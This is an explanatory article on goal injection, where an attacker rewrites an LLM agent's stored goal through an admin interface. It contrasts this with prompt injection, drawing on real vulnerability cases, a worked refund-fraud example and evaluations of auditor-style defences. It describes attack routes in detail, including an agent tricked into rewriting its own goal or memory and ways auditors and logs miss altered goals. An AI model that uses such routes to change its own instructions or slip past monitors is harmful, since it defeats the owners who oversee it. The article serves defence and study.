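# Goal injection through administrative interfaces in LLM agents, and how it differs from prompt injection

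## Where are an agent's goals kept, and who is meant to set them?

An LLM agent is a program that runs a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) in a loop with tools, memory and a stored goal, so that it can take actions such as replying to customers, sorting invoices or writing software. Its goal depends largely on text and settings that its owner saved beforehand, usually through an administrative interface. This is any route intended for creating, configuring, scheduling or tasking agents, such as a dashboard, a management API (a set of commands that other programs can send), an import function or an agent builder. In goal injection through an administrative interface, an attacker gets into one of these without permission and saves a different goal, which the agent loads as if the owner had written it. This differs from the better-known prompt injection,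 in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other content that the agent reads while it works.

### The agent loop

Most agents work in roughly the same way. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an unusually full account of one of them, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The program first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. It contains the standing instructions (the text loaded at every run that sets out the agent's role, goal and limits), a list of available tools, some facts about the computer, and the user's request. The program sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This repeats until the model returns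 a final answer.

The model only produces text, and the surrounding program turns some of that text into commands, edits or emails. In Codex, the model keeps nothing between calls, so each request includes the entire history again, with the old prompt at the start of the new one. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The model would then receive the standing instructions hundreds of times, ahead of everything the agent had found since, and would start from them each time it chose an action. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the list of past messages with a shorter one, but it sends the main instructions in a separate field of the request.

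### Places where a goal can sit

The program can fetch a goal from several places, and different people normally write to each.

| Place | What it holds | Who normally writes it | When the agent loads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Role, general goal, limits | The developer, or the business that deploys the agent | At every call to the model |
| Role or playbook record | The goal and working steps of one named agent | Whoever builds the agent in a dashboard or through an API | At every run or conversational turn |
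| Task queue | Single jobs waiting for an agent | Users, staff, other software, or an orchestrator (an agent or program that divides work among other agents) | When it takes its next job |
| Schedule | A saved task with a time attached | An operator or user | At the set time, often with nobody watching |
| Configuration file | Instructions, tools, permissions | The developer or the machine's administrator | Usually when the program starts |
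| Long-term memory | Facts, preferences and notes from earlier sessions | Mostly the agent itself | When a search of the memory returns the entry |

Such records are ordinary in commercial products. In Dialogflow CX, a Google service for building conversational agents, a developer writes a "playbook" for each kind of task. According to Google Cloud, a playbook contains a name, goals, instructions, sample conversations and parameters, which store information such as the user's input. Google Cloud says the service combines this saved material with the conversation so far to make the prompt at every turn. *Resource: Playbook*, a Google Cloud reference page for the management API, lists the goal as a plain text field in the same record as the playbook's display name.

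CrewAI, which makes a framework for running teams of agents, gives each agent a role, a goal and a backstory, again as text, and describes the goal as the objective that "guides the agent's decision-making". In a new project these sit in a folder of agent files, and according to CrewAI, the run command loads the definition directly. Codex has a configuration file in the user's home folder. If that file points to a set of instructions, Codex uses them instead of the ones that came with the program. Another setting in the file supplies text that Codex passes to the model with the same rank as a developer's message. So anyone who can edit the file can change the agent's purpose without changing the model or typing anything into the chat.

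Long-term memory is hard to place in the table because the agent writes much of it from material it has come across, so a stranger may be able to shape it without administrative access. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes long-term memory from the active conversation, stores that last for one session, and learned patterns of tool use. It cites an attack called MINJA that used only queries to plant memory entries, with a 98.2% success rate for inserting them. A goal found in memory may have come from the owner's settings page or from an email the agent read, and the entry may not record which.

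### Control plane, data plane and the checks between them

Network engineers distinguish a router's control plane, which determines where traffic should go, from its data plane, which moves the traffic. The same distinction is useful for agents. Their control plane determines which agents exist, what they are for and what they may do. It includes system prompts, playbook records and schedules. Their data plane carries the content they work on, such as emails, web pages, support tickets and tool results. A customer's email belongs to the data plane even if it consists entirely of instructions. A task queue can belong to both planes, since one job may contain both an assignment from the owner and a message from a customer.

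Ordinary software guards a control plane with authentication, which establishes who is making a request, typically through a password or key, and authorisation, which establishes whether that party may do what they have requested. A support clerk who logs in to the company's agent dashboard has passed authentication, but the dashboard should also check whether the clerk is authorised to rewrite the refund agent's goal. A badly built dashboard may check only the password. Both checks belong in the software that saves the goal, before a prompt reaches the model.

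The two planes come together in the prompt. The program puts the owner's goal and the customer's email into one sequence of tokens (the numbered fragments of text that a model processes), where they are separated mostly by labels. Chu observes that tool results typically enter this sequence without any explicit mark of how far to trust them.

### The order of authority

Each message in a prompt carries a role, such as system, user or tool, and model developers train their models to rank instructions by it. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, give the short version: system instructions take precedence over the user's, and the user's over any that appear in third-party content. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) adds a rung for conversation history and writes the order as

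sys ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool,

where ≻ means "outranks". Its example has a system prompt that forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, then a message from the user, then an email that a tool has fetched. The label alone does not settle what the email is. The same words can carry an instruction in one context and mere information in another, and the model has to work out which.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, has more levels. Root rules rank highest. They come only from the document and its detailed policies, and no message can override them. The lower levels are, in order, system-level rules, which only OpenAI sets; instructions from developers (the customers who build products on the model); instructions from users; and guidelines, which context alone can override. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier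 messages have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one. A company's standing instructions for its agent normally rank as developer messages under this scheme, although research papers usually call them the system prompt. In the examples in OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a safety rule overrides a user's request for help making a bomb, while a user's request for a "roast" generally overrides a weaker default against abuse.

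The ranking in Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, is looser. Operators, the businesses that deploy Claude, usually get more trust than users, but users keep some protections whatever the operator writes. A party's role in the conversation determines whether it counts as an operator, and an orchestrator can be the operator for the agents beneath it. Anthropic compares the operator to a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted manager or employer". Claude should follow an unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, as when an airline's system prompt forbids discussing current weather. It should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential for harm rises. Claude should treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information to weigh.

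All this is a trained tendency, and it can fail. According to *Model Spec*, OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes models that give a lower-ranking user request so much weight that it overrides the system's constraint. The labels are also coarse. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), developers fix them during training, models learn fewer than five tiers, and it is unclear whether they can generalise to many more. A company might well want its security team's instructions to outrank its marketing team's, but if both arrive in the system prompt, they carry the same label.

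### What the model cannot check

Suppose a shop runs an agent whose saved goal includes the sentence "Approve refunds of up to £50 and pass larger ones to a supervisor." On Monday, someone opens the dashboard, changes 50 to 500 and saves the goal. When the program loads the goal on Tuesday, the prompt is identical whether the manager or an intruder made the change. The database may record who edited the goal and when, but the model receives only the edited sentence.

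The shop could have its program copy the editor's name into the prompt as well, but that would only add more text, and the name would be the manager's if the intruder had used the manager's account. OpenAI's message format has no field that would show who really wrote the text. A message has a role, some content and a few technical settings. The application sets the role, which is a category such as "developer", never a particular person. *Model Spec* even allows developers to send "assistant" messages that the model did not produce.

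Anthropic asks Claude to be wary when text in a user's turn claims, without verification, to come from the operator, and to give it no more than a user's trust if it tries to unlock something. That precaution doesn't apply to the altered refund sentence, because it appears where the operator's instructions belong. The model can still judge the content, and an instruction that looks plainly harmful may conflict with a root rule or fail Anthropic's test of a plausible business reason. But a refund limit of £500 looks like a business decision, and it usually is one.

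### A working definition

Goal injection is an unauthorised write of an objective into an agent's standing instructions or task store, which includes its queue and schedule, through an administrative interface. A write changes saved content that the agent will load later, so a chat message does not qualify. A change that doesn't affect the agent's purpose, such as deleting a log, does not qualify either. Attacks like MINJA fall outside the definition because they reach the agent's memory through its ordinary inputs. An employee who abuses their editing rights is a borderline case because the software authorised the write but the owner would not have.

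"Goal injection" is a descriptive phrase, not a standard term. Chu's survey, which covers 116 papers, sorts attacks on agents into seven layers and names 28 representative threats. These include planning hijacking, memory poisoning, privilege escalation and indirect prompt injection, but not goal injection. Its absence is weak evidence, since Chu's search systematically excluded vendor advisories and security-conference talks, where dashboard flaws are likely to appear. But advisories can describe such flaws with older web-security terms: missing authentication, missing authorisation, or cross-site request forgery (making a logged-in person's browser send a change that the person did not intend). Anyone describing such a case should report the label its source used, and add "goal injection" only to say what the flaw let the attacker do.

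## How does a write to an administrative interface become an agent's action?

An unauthorised edit becomes an agent's action in five steps. The attacker reaches the interface, the software accepts the write, the software stores the new objective, the agent loads it on its next run, and the agent plans and acts on it with its normal permissions. Each step calls for a different check, and any one of them can stop the attack if it works.

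### From the request to the action

To reach the interface, an attacker needs a network route to it and usually a way to log in. The checks at this point are authentication and a network boundary, such as keeping the dashboard on the company's internal network. PraisonAI, an open-source agent framework, included an agent server that had neither by default. According to GitHub's *PraisonAI* (2026), anyone who could connect to the server could read its agents' names, their roles and the first 100 characters of their instructions. The flaw allowed only reading, but it would help an attacker choose which agent to target. *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue, describes how attackers may do such reconnaissance by opening the configuration dashboard or files directly, or by asking the agent which tools it has.

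When the request arrives, the software has to authorise it by deciding whether this user may change this agent. This check can be very permissive by design. In Anthropic's hosted service for agents, one update command replaces an agent's system prompt. Nowicki (2026), in *Managed Agents tutorial*, points out that the command has no built-in approval step and that any key in the workspace can call it, so a key made for a minor reporting script could rewrite the prompt. When companies kept the prompt in their code, a change to it normally went through the same review, automated tests and deployment as any other code change.

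The software then stores the objective, and can keep it as a draft until a second person approves it. Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for building agents, has part of this arrangement. AWS's *Deploy an agent* explains that edits change only a working draft, while the live application calls an alias, which is a named pointer to a fixed version of the agent. An attacker who edits the draft must therefore also point the alias at a new version, but this takes only one more request if one stolen credential allows both.

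Whether the next run loads the new text depends on how the calling program requests the agent. In Anthropic's service, a program that gives only the agent's ID gets the latest version the next time it opens a session. If the program also gives a version number, it keeps getting that version even after someone saves a newer one. Nowicki recommends "pinning" production systems to a version number and reviewing any change to that number. Anyone can then create a new version, but it receives no traffic until somebody approves it.

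Nowicki's demonstration suggests how little text is needed to change an agent's actions. An agent sorted 20 support tickets among four teams, and its original prompt told it to go by the customer's actual problem and ignore surface keywords. Nowicki then added a rule that sent any ticket mentioning API usage or rate limits to the platform team, ahead of every other consideration. The agent's score on billing tickets fell from four out of five to two out of five, while its scores for the other three teams stayed perfect. A change of two tickets is a small sample, and this was a clumsy edit by a legitimate owner, not an attack. But an attacker's edit would go through the same steps, and nothing in the process produced an error.

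Once the model has read the objective, the only remaining safeguards are checks on its actions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) distinguishes capability gates, which determine which tools an agent has, such as a refund tool, from per-call authorisation, which determines whether the agent may make a particular refund, of a given amount, to a given account. Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three toolkits (LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit) and found that all three had capability gates but none checked the values in each call by default. In a test with an imitation payment system, LangChain's normal code carried out a request to send a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

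Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, refused the identical request because the account was not on the operator's approved list. For payments, it also requires the amount to be a finite number from 0 up to and including a ceiling, and it refuses anything that causes an error. It blocked all 48 prepared bypass attempts, although an earlier prototype had let through an amount that was "not a number", a special value that a simple "greater than" test does not catch.

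The study concerns attackers who plant text in content, but the check looks only at the proposed call, so it should work just as well when the bad instruction comes from the agent's own saved goal. It does require that the attacker can't change the operator's limits. Someone who has broken into a dashboard that holds both the goal and the limits can raise the limits too. Defences that look for suspicious instructions have a more basic problem. For example, *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a defence against prompt injection, assumes that the system prompt is trustworthy.

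### The ways in, by the check that fails

*System Prompt Poisoning* (Guo and Cai, 2025) sorts attacks on stored prompts by whether the attacker gets in through a flaw in the application, through a flaw in a library it uses, or by intercepting the connection between the developer and the model. It also describes a passive route, in which the victim installs software that already contains the malicious prompt. Interception is not goal injection as defined here, because it changes the text in transit and saves nothing through an administrative interface. For attacks that do use such an interface, it is more useful to sort by which check failed, because someone will have to repair that check.

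Some interfaces, such as the one in PraisonAI's agent server, have no authentication. The closest available count covers servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues, which found that over 40% of 7,973 live servers exposed tools without authentication. The survey also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, a standard way of granting access, and found at least one authentication flaw in every one. Because these figures are for tool servers rather than settings pages, they are weak evidence of how many dashboards are open, but they suggest that people who deploy agent software often leave out authentication or implement it incorrectly.

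Other interfaces authenticate users but don't check what they are authorised to do. In PraisonAI's separate platform product, a member of any workspace could read, change or delete agents in other workspaces, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-47419* (2026). The code checked that the user belonged to the workspace named in the request, then fetched the agent by its identifier without checking that the agent belonged to that workspace. An attacker needed the agent's identifier but no special role.

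Developers may also restrict one way of making a change but overlook another with the same effect. Import functions seem prone to this. Paperclip, an open-source program for managing teams of agents, allowed only administrators to create a "company" of agents directly, but Layani (2026), in *Breaking the Paperclip*, found that lower-ranked users could import one. VulDB's *Google Cloud Dialogflow CX 2026 Playbook Import authorization* records that Google's Dialogflow CX lacked an authorisation check on playbook imports until a patch on 15 March 2026. Cybersecurity Help's *Missing Authorization in LibreChat* (2026) describes a gap in file uploads in LibreChat, an open-source chat application, that let users add files to agents they had no permission to edit. Adding a file is closer to planting content than to writing a goal, but it still changes someone else's agent.

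In cross-site request forgery, an attacker composes a request that the victim's browser sends while the victim is logged in. The research group Zenity Labs found such a flaw, which it called AgentForger, in ChatGPT's agent builder. A single click on a link could create an agent in the victim's account because the builder didn't check that the user intended the request, for example by requiring them to press a confirmation button.

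A related mistake is to trust any request that comes from the local machine. Programs that developers run on their own computers often have no login, on the assumption that only the owner can send requests from there. But the owner's web browser also runs there, and it runs code from whatever pages the owner visits. Layani found that a malicious page could send commands through the browser to Paperclip's local mode, which accepted them as an administrator's.

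An attacker can also change an agent's goals without using the administrative interface. Goals are often stored in a database table, and a poorly coded search box elsewhere in the application may pass a visitor's text into a database command. An attacker may be able to use this flaw, called SQL injection, to rewrite the goals, bypassing the settings page's checks. Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal assistant, had a flaw of this type. For the attack to work, the application must fail to separate input from commands, and the database permissions must fail to stop a search function from writing to the settings table.

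An attacker with stolen or insider credentials can get through authentication and authorisation even when both work correctly. The damage depends on what each credential allows and whether a second person has to approve the change. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes an attack on Dialogflow CX in which permission to edit one agent was enough to take over others in the same project.

Finally, some agents can edit their own settings. A coding agent may be able to write to the folder that holds its configuration file, and an office agent may hold a key to the management API. The attacker then doesn't need to reach the interface, because an instruction hidden in a web page could cause the agent to make the change itself. The prompt injection would then leave a saved goal that outlasts the session. These systems lack a rule that denies the agent's own credentials write access to its control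 plane. Mellafe Zuvic requires the same separation for payment limits, which must not come from a model's output, even indirectly.

### Four kinds of write

An attacker who gets in may be able to do several different things, and they leave different traces.

The most direct is to alter an existing goal. An established label for this is MITRE D3FEND's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, which covers changes to the system prompt along with changes to knowledge sources and tool settings. The entry notes that such a change persists beyond the life of a single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. Guo and Cai call an attack on the prompt itself "system prompt poisoning" and define it formally. If *sᵗ* is the original system prompt, *sᵖ* the poisoned one and *f* the process by which the model produces its answer, the attacker looks for an *sᵖ* and a non-empty set *X* of user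 prompts such that

f(sᵖ, x) ≠ f(sᵗ, x) for every x in X.

The formula requires the new prompt to change the answer for some inputs. It shows why the attack lasts, since the attacker does not have to be present when a user sends one of those inputs. But it does not include who made the edit, so it applies equally to Nowicki's routing rule, which changed the answers to at least two billing tickets.

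An attacker can also add a new task to the agent's queue or schedule without changing its standing instructions. A one-time task may finish before anyone looks, while a scheduled one runs again. VulnCheck's *AgentGPT 1.0.0 Authorization Bypass via Agent Task Creation* describes a mild case in AgentGPT, which its developers have since archived. A logged-in user could add tasks to another user's run if they had its identifier. VulnCheck rates the severity as low and lists the consequences as a corrupted task history, an exhausted step limit, and higher model costs for the victim.

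Creating a new agent gives the attacker more freedom, because the attacker can choose its goal and tools together. MITRE D3FEND lists this as *Deploy AI Agent*. A new agent has no earlier version to compare it with, so an owner who reviews changes to known agents could miss it unless they notice that the list of agents has grown.

The attacker may instead change the permissions or approvals around a goal without changing its wording, so the saved goal would not reveal the change. Strictly, this is not goal injection, since nobody has written an objective, but it can matter just as much. An agent with the goal "keep the customer database tidy" is fairly safe while a person confirms each deletion, but much less safe once someone turns off the confirmation. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) says that actions that write to other systems require human approval by default, but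 that agent builders can configure this.

One request can combine several of these changes. AWS's *UpdateAgent*, the reference page for Bedrock's update command, lists the agent's instructions, the role that gives it access to other resources, and its guardrail settings as fields of the same request. AgentForger created an agent, switched off approvals and added schedules, all from one link.

### A constructed example: the refund desk

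Suppose the shop with the £50 refund limit now handles 400 tickets a day with three agents. An orchestrator reads each ticket and decides what to do, an order agent looks up purchases, and a payments agent sends the money. The £50 limit is a line in the orchestrator's stored goal, and the supervisor pays larger refunds from a separate screen. The shop's program opens a new session for every ticket, always with the latest version of each agent.

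At 21:40 on Monday, someone logs in to the dashboard with the manager's stolen password and changes £50 to £500. The login is valid and the manager's account has permission to edit goals, so the software saves the new text as version 8 without requiring anyone's approval. The agent loads that version when it handles the first ticket on Tuesday morning.

One of Tuesday's tickets is from the attacker, who has bought a coffee machine for £480 and falsely claims that it arrived broken. The orchestrator receives its altered goal, its list of tools and the ticket. It asks the order agent to check the purchase. The order agent receives only its own unaltered instructions and this question, and correctly replies that the shop delivered the machine six days ago for £480. Because £480 is under the £500 limit, the orchestrator tells the payments agent to refund the order. The payments agent's instructions,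 also unaltered, are to pay whatever the orchestrator approves, so it refunds the £480.

Two of the three agents never receive the altered line. Some real systems separate agents in this way. According to Anthropic's *Multiagent sessions*, each agent in a team has its own system prompt, tools and conversation history, although the agents share files and stored credentials. Someone who examined the payments agent's prompt, or even its whole conversation, would find only a normal instruction from its normal source.

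Suppose 300 of the 400 tickets are refund claims that pass the order check: 240 for £50 or less, 54 for between £50 and £500, and 6 for more. Under the old goal, the agents would have paid 240 and passed 60 to the supervisor. Now they pay 294 and pass on 6. Most of the extra 54 are honest claims that the supervisor would probably have approved. If five of them are the attacker's, at £480 each, the shop loses £2,400 that day.

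| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard login log | The manager's account logged in at 21:40 on Monday | Who was using the account |
| Version history of the goal | Version 8 replaced version 7 and has one more zero | Whether the manager wanted the change |
| Traces of the agents' runs | 294 successful calls to the payments agent | Possibly, which instructions the orchestrator had |
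| Payment ledger | 294 refunds, none above £500 | What the limit was supposed to be |
| Supervisor's queue | 6 cases, where about 60 would be usual | Where the others went |

None of these records contains an error, because every component worked as configured. The traces may not include the altered goal. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a developing standard for what such traces should contain, marks the system instructions as "opt-in", so a program that follows the standard can leave them out. Without them, an investigator would need the version number to connect Tuesday's payments with Monday's edit.

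Products differ in how much of this they keep. OpenAI says that business customers can retrieve the full configuration of every workspace agent, a log of every change and a trace of every run. Varonis found that Google's logs for Dialogflow CX did not capture the exact configuration changes, and that an attacker could later restore the original settings. If the refund desk's attacker restored the original settings on Tuesday night, a system with permanent versions would show a version 9 identical to version 7, while a system that stored only the current text might show only a recent modification date.

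Pinning the orchestrator to version 7 would have kept the new limit out of Tuesday's runs, if the manager's account could not also change the pin. A £50 ceiling in the refund tool would have blocked all 54 extra payments without disrupting normal work, since the supervisor pays larger refunds separately. The shop would have to store that ceiling outside the dashboard the attacker used.

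## How does this differ from ordinary prompt injection?

The attacker in the refund desk case changed a saved goal and relied on the model to follow it. A prompt injection attacker leaves the saved goal unchanged and tries to make the model deviate from it, using text that reaches the model by another route. Both attacks can lead to the same improper refund, but they exploit different faults, so fixing one may not fix the other.

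### Direct and indirect prompt injection

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) defines direct prompt injection as an attack in which the attacker writes a user message that overrides the system instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in outside material, such as a web page, email or document, that the agent retrieves while working. The paper separates both from jailbreaking, in which the attacker is typically the user and wants the model to produce content that its safety training forbids.

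Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, put the difference into symbols. Let A be the agent, I_sys its system instruction, I_user the user's request and C any outside content it has retrieved. Leaving aside the history of earlier steps, the agent's next tool call is

T = A(I_sys, I_user, C).

A direct injection adds a malicious instruction δ to the request, giving A(I_sys, I_user + δ, C), where C is empty. An indirect injection adds it to the content, giving A(I_sys, I_user, C + δ). Both leave I_sys as the owner wrote it. Goal injection, which Ying and colleagues do not consider, would replace I_sys with an altered instruction I_sys′, giving A(I_sys′, I_user, C).

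A malicious ticket at the refund desk could be a direct or an indirect prompt injection. It is direct if the shop's program passes the ticket to the orchestrator as a user message, and indirect if the orchestrator fetches the ticket with a tool. In the indirect case, a model that ranks instructions properly should give the text less weight than a user message.

Loose wording can hide the distinction between these attacks and goal injection. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) is a set of slides on the work of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of the main software risks. It describes direct injections as ones that "overwrite system prompts". In a chat, this can only mean the model stops following the system prompt. The stored prompt hasn't changed, and the next customer's session will load it intact.

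### Comparing the three attacks

| | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Goal injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | The user's message | An email, web page, document or tool result | A dashboard, management API, import function or other administrative interface |
| What fails | The model's judgement | The model's judgement | The application's authentication or authorisation |
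| Authority of the text | A user's | None of its own | The owner's |
| How long it lasts | Usually one conversation | One run, or as long as agents keep finding the content | Until someone changes the goal back |
| Whom it affects | Usually the attacker's own session | Anyone whose agent reads the content | Every user of the agent, and any agents that share its settings or take its orders |
| Where it leaves traces | The conversation log | The content, and the trace of the run that read it | Login records and version history, if the product keeps them |
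| Who can fix it | The model's developer, and the application's developer by limiting tools | The same people, and whoever filters the content | The application's developer or administrator |

The most reliable way to tell the attacks apart is by which component fails. Prompt injection exploits the model's judgement, while goal injection through an administrative interface usually exploits a missing or faulty authorisation check. The model's judgement fails erratically. When Ying and colleagues tried seven styles of prompt injection on an agent with no defences, the direct versions succeeded in 83% to 97% of cases, depending on the style. Six of the indirect versions succeeded in only 2% to 4% of cases, but the seventh, named "Important", succeeded in 45%. An authorisation check is much more predictable, because a correct one blocks an attacker's edit, which would otherwise go through every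 time. Theft of a manager's password is an exception, since the software's checks then work as designed and the weakness is in how the company protects its accounts.

An instruction that has lasted for weeks could have come from either goal injection or prompt injection, so persistence alone doesn't show which attack occurred. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American research organisation still updates, has an entry for malicious prompts that enter through public-facing applications such as email or a service desk, and these may stay on the victim's system for a long time and affect several users and AI tools. According to Invicti (2026), a security company, the 2026 edition of OWASP's list for language-model applications widened its entry on prompt injection to include persistence in memory. It helps to ask whether outsiders were supposed to be able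 to write where the instruction was stored. Strangers need to be able to submit text to a ticket system, but they should not be able to change the field that holds an agent's goal.

The two attacks also look different in a trace. Someone who reads the full trace of a run may notice an indirect injection because it is an instruction where there should only be information, such as a command in the middle of a customer's complaint. A changed goal appears where instructions belong, so to notice it the reader needs an older version of the goal or needs to know what the owner wanted.

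A developer can fix goal injection by adding the missing check to the dashboard, without changing the model. Prompt injection has no single fix like this, although application developers can do a lot to reduce it. *IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and team-chat tasks, to test attacks that an AI system refined after each failure. Against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most vulnerable of the four models tested, the attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with no defences. Marking off outside text with delimiters lowered this to 18.8%, and a filter on the agent's tools lowered it to 0.4%. Chen and colleagues attribute the filter's success to its isolation of tool calls from untrusted content. If they are right, the same filter would probably do little against goal injection, because the program would class the attacker's goal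 as trusted.

### A calculation for the refund desk

Suppose an attacker wants the shop's customer records, and has an instruction that tells the agent to send a copy of the customer's details to an outside address. The attacker could hide it in one ticket. If the orchestrator obeys such tickets 30% of the time, the expected number of affected tickets is

1 × 0.3 = 0.3.

The attacker could instead save the instruction in the orchestrator's goal. The desk handles 400 tickets a day. If the orchestrator obeys its altered goal on 90% of them, and nobody notices for five days, the expected number is

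400 × 5 × 0.9 = 1,800.

The second number is 6,000 times the first. Only a factor of three arises because the model follows its own goal more often (90% against 30%). The remaining factor of 2,000 is the number of tickets that the altered goal reaches.

The 30% is a plausible middle figure, but the true rate depends heavily on the model. On AgentDojo, Chen and colleagues' refined attacks succeeded between 17.5% and 47.8% of the time across four models. Hofer and colleagues got 45.2% against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and about 5% against GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. Attacks they had tuned on small models did not transfer to GPT-5. The 90% is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If the orchestrator obeyed the altered goal on only 5% of tickets, that would still be 100 tickets.

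An attacker could send more than one ticket, but they would need 6,000 malicious tickets to match the altered goal at these rates. That is 1,200 a day, three times the shop's normal traffic, and somebody would probably notice.

Two features of the example make goal injection look more effective. First, the instruction applies to every ticket. The higher refund limit affected only 54 a day, which would give 54 × 5 × 0.9 = 243 affected tickets. Second, the calculation assumes the attacker is already in the dashboard, but most people can't log in as the manager, whereas anyone can send a ticket. At these rates, trying the dashboard would affect more tickets on average than sending a ticket only if the chance of getting in is better than one in 6,000. A shop with working access controls and well-protected accounts might keep the chance below that, but if the dashboard has no login, the chance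 is close to one.

### What researchers assume the attacker can't do

In recent papers on prompt injection, the threat model, which states what the attacker can and can't do, usually assumes that the attacker can't change the stored goal. Ying and colleagues assume that the attacker can only manipulate the inputs the agent receives, not modify the agent, its system instruction or its tools. Chen and colleagues give their attacker control of one outside data source but no access to the system prompt, and they exclude "infrastructure-level compromises". *Agent-Sentry* trusts the system prompt and assumes that the user, the model, the tools' code and the surrounding program are trustworthy at the start. Hofer and colleagues assume an attacker who may know the prompt templates and tools in full but can't control the system prompt or the user's input.

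These four papers are a small sample, but it makes sense for them to assume that the attacker cannot rewrite the system prompt. They test whether a model can resist instructions from someone with no authority, and if the attacker could rewrite the system prompt, obedience would no longer count as a failure of the model. The assumption also limits what their results show. A defence that blocks 99% of injected emails may block far fewer actions that come from an altered goal, and its published score can't be used to estimate how many.

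### Defences that trust the stored goal

AgentVisor builds the assumption into a defence. A second model, the auditor, reviews each tool call before the program runs it. The program never shows the auditor the raw emails or web pages, to keep the attacker from influencing it as well. The auditor receives the system instruction, the user's request and a cleaned-up history. It checks whether the system instruction permits the tool, whether the purpose of the call matches the user's request and the task so far, and whether details such as the recipient of a message match too. Attacks against this defence succeeded only 0.65% of the time on average.

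In the refund desk example, the limit has been raised and the attacker falsely claims £480. The auditor would probably approve the refund because a refund agent is allowed to use a refund tool, the user has asked for a refund, and the amount matches the order. Its isolation from malicious emails doesn't help, because the altered text reaches it as the trusted instruction.

The defence might do better against the instruction to copy customers' details. The altered goal permits the email tool, so the first check passes. But the second compares the action with the user's request, and no customer asked the shop to send their address to a stranger. The auditor would return an explanation and let the agent revise its call once. In the published design, the program runs the revised call without another audit. The agent would make that revision under the attacker's system instruction, rather than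 the legitimate one it has when the injection arrives by email. It might heed the auditor or try the same thing again, and Ying and colleagues had no reason to test which it would do.

*Agent-Sentry* instead learns from an agent's past legitimate runs which sequences of actions are normal. It also traces each value in a tool call to the user's prompt or an earlier tool call, but not to the system prompt, so an outside address planted in the goal might stand out as having no trusted source. If the simpler checks were inconclusive, a judge model would compare the action with the user's prompt. The £480 refund would be harder to catch because it uses the same tools in the same order as an honest one. The baseline of normal behaviour would also become less useful if the shop relearned it from runs made after the change.

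So these defences may catch an altered goal that produces actions the user never asked for. They are weaker against a change to a rule the user has no say in, such as a limit, a priority or an exception, and weaker still for agents that run on a schedule. A nightly agent may have no user present, and the saved task may be the only request. An attacker who changes that task changes both the agent's orders and the text the auditor would compare its actions against. To catch that, the shop needs a standard that the attacker can't edit through the same interface.

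### When one attack leads to the other

An attacker can also use both methods in sequence. MITRE's *AI Agent* entry describes attackers who use a victim's own agent as a remote-controlled foothold. They may first change the agent's behaviour through prompt injection, then keep control by modifying its configuration or poisoning its context.

Suppose the refund orchestrator holds a key to the management API, and text in a ticket causes it to rewrite its own goal. The attack starts as prompt injection, because the model wrongly obeys the ticket, and becomes goal injection when the text ends up in a field reserved for the manager. If 30% of attempts succeed and the altered goal runs for the full five days, or 1,800 tickets, one malicious ticket affects an expected 0.3 × 1,800 = 540 tickets, compared with 0.3 if the injection affected only that ticket.

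The saved text also gains the owner's authority, which it lacked in the ticket, because the next session loads it as part of the goal. Some agents refuse to use certain tools while untrusted content is in the conversation, and MITRE notes that attackers may evade this defence by delaying their instructions until a later interaction. A rewritten goal has the same effect, since the next session needn't contain the malicious ticket that would have triggered the defence.

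If the orchestrator only saves a note such as "this customer always gets a full refund" in its memory, the established label is instead MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, which covers attacks that prompt a model to add instructions or preferences to its memory. The note can last as long as a changed goal, which is one reason for an investigator to check both the memory and the stored goal.

An attacker can also use the administrative interface to set up a later prompt injection. With access to the dashboard, they might leave the goal unchanged but connect the agent to a document they control, or switch off human confirmation. The harmful instruction could then arrive in the document weeks later, as an ordinary indirect injection. An investigator who looked only at the final run would blame the document and might miss the settings change that made the attack possible.

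Agent builders can further complicate the classification because they may turn a person's plain-language request into saved settings. Anyone classifying a case such as AgentForger should specify whether the builder wrongly trusted the request, the model wrongly followed some text, or both.

### The established labels

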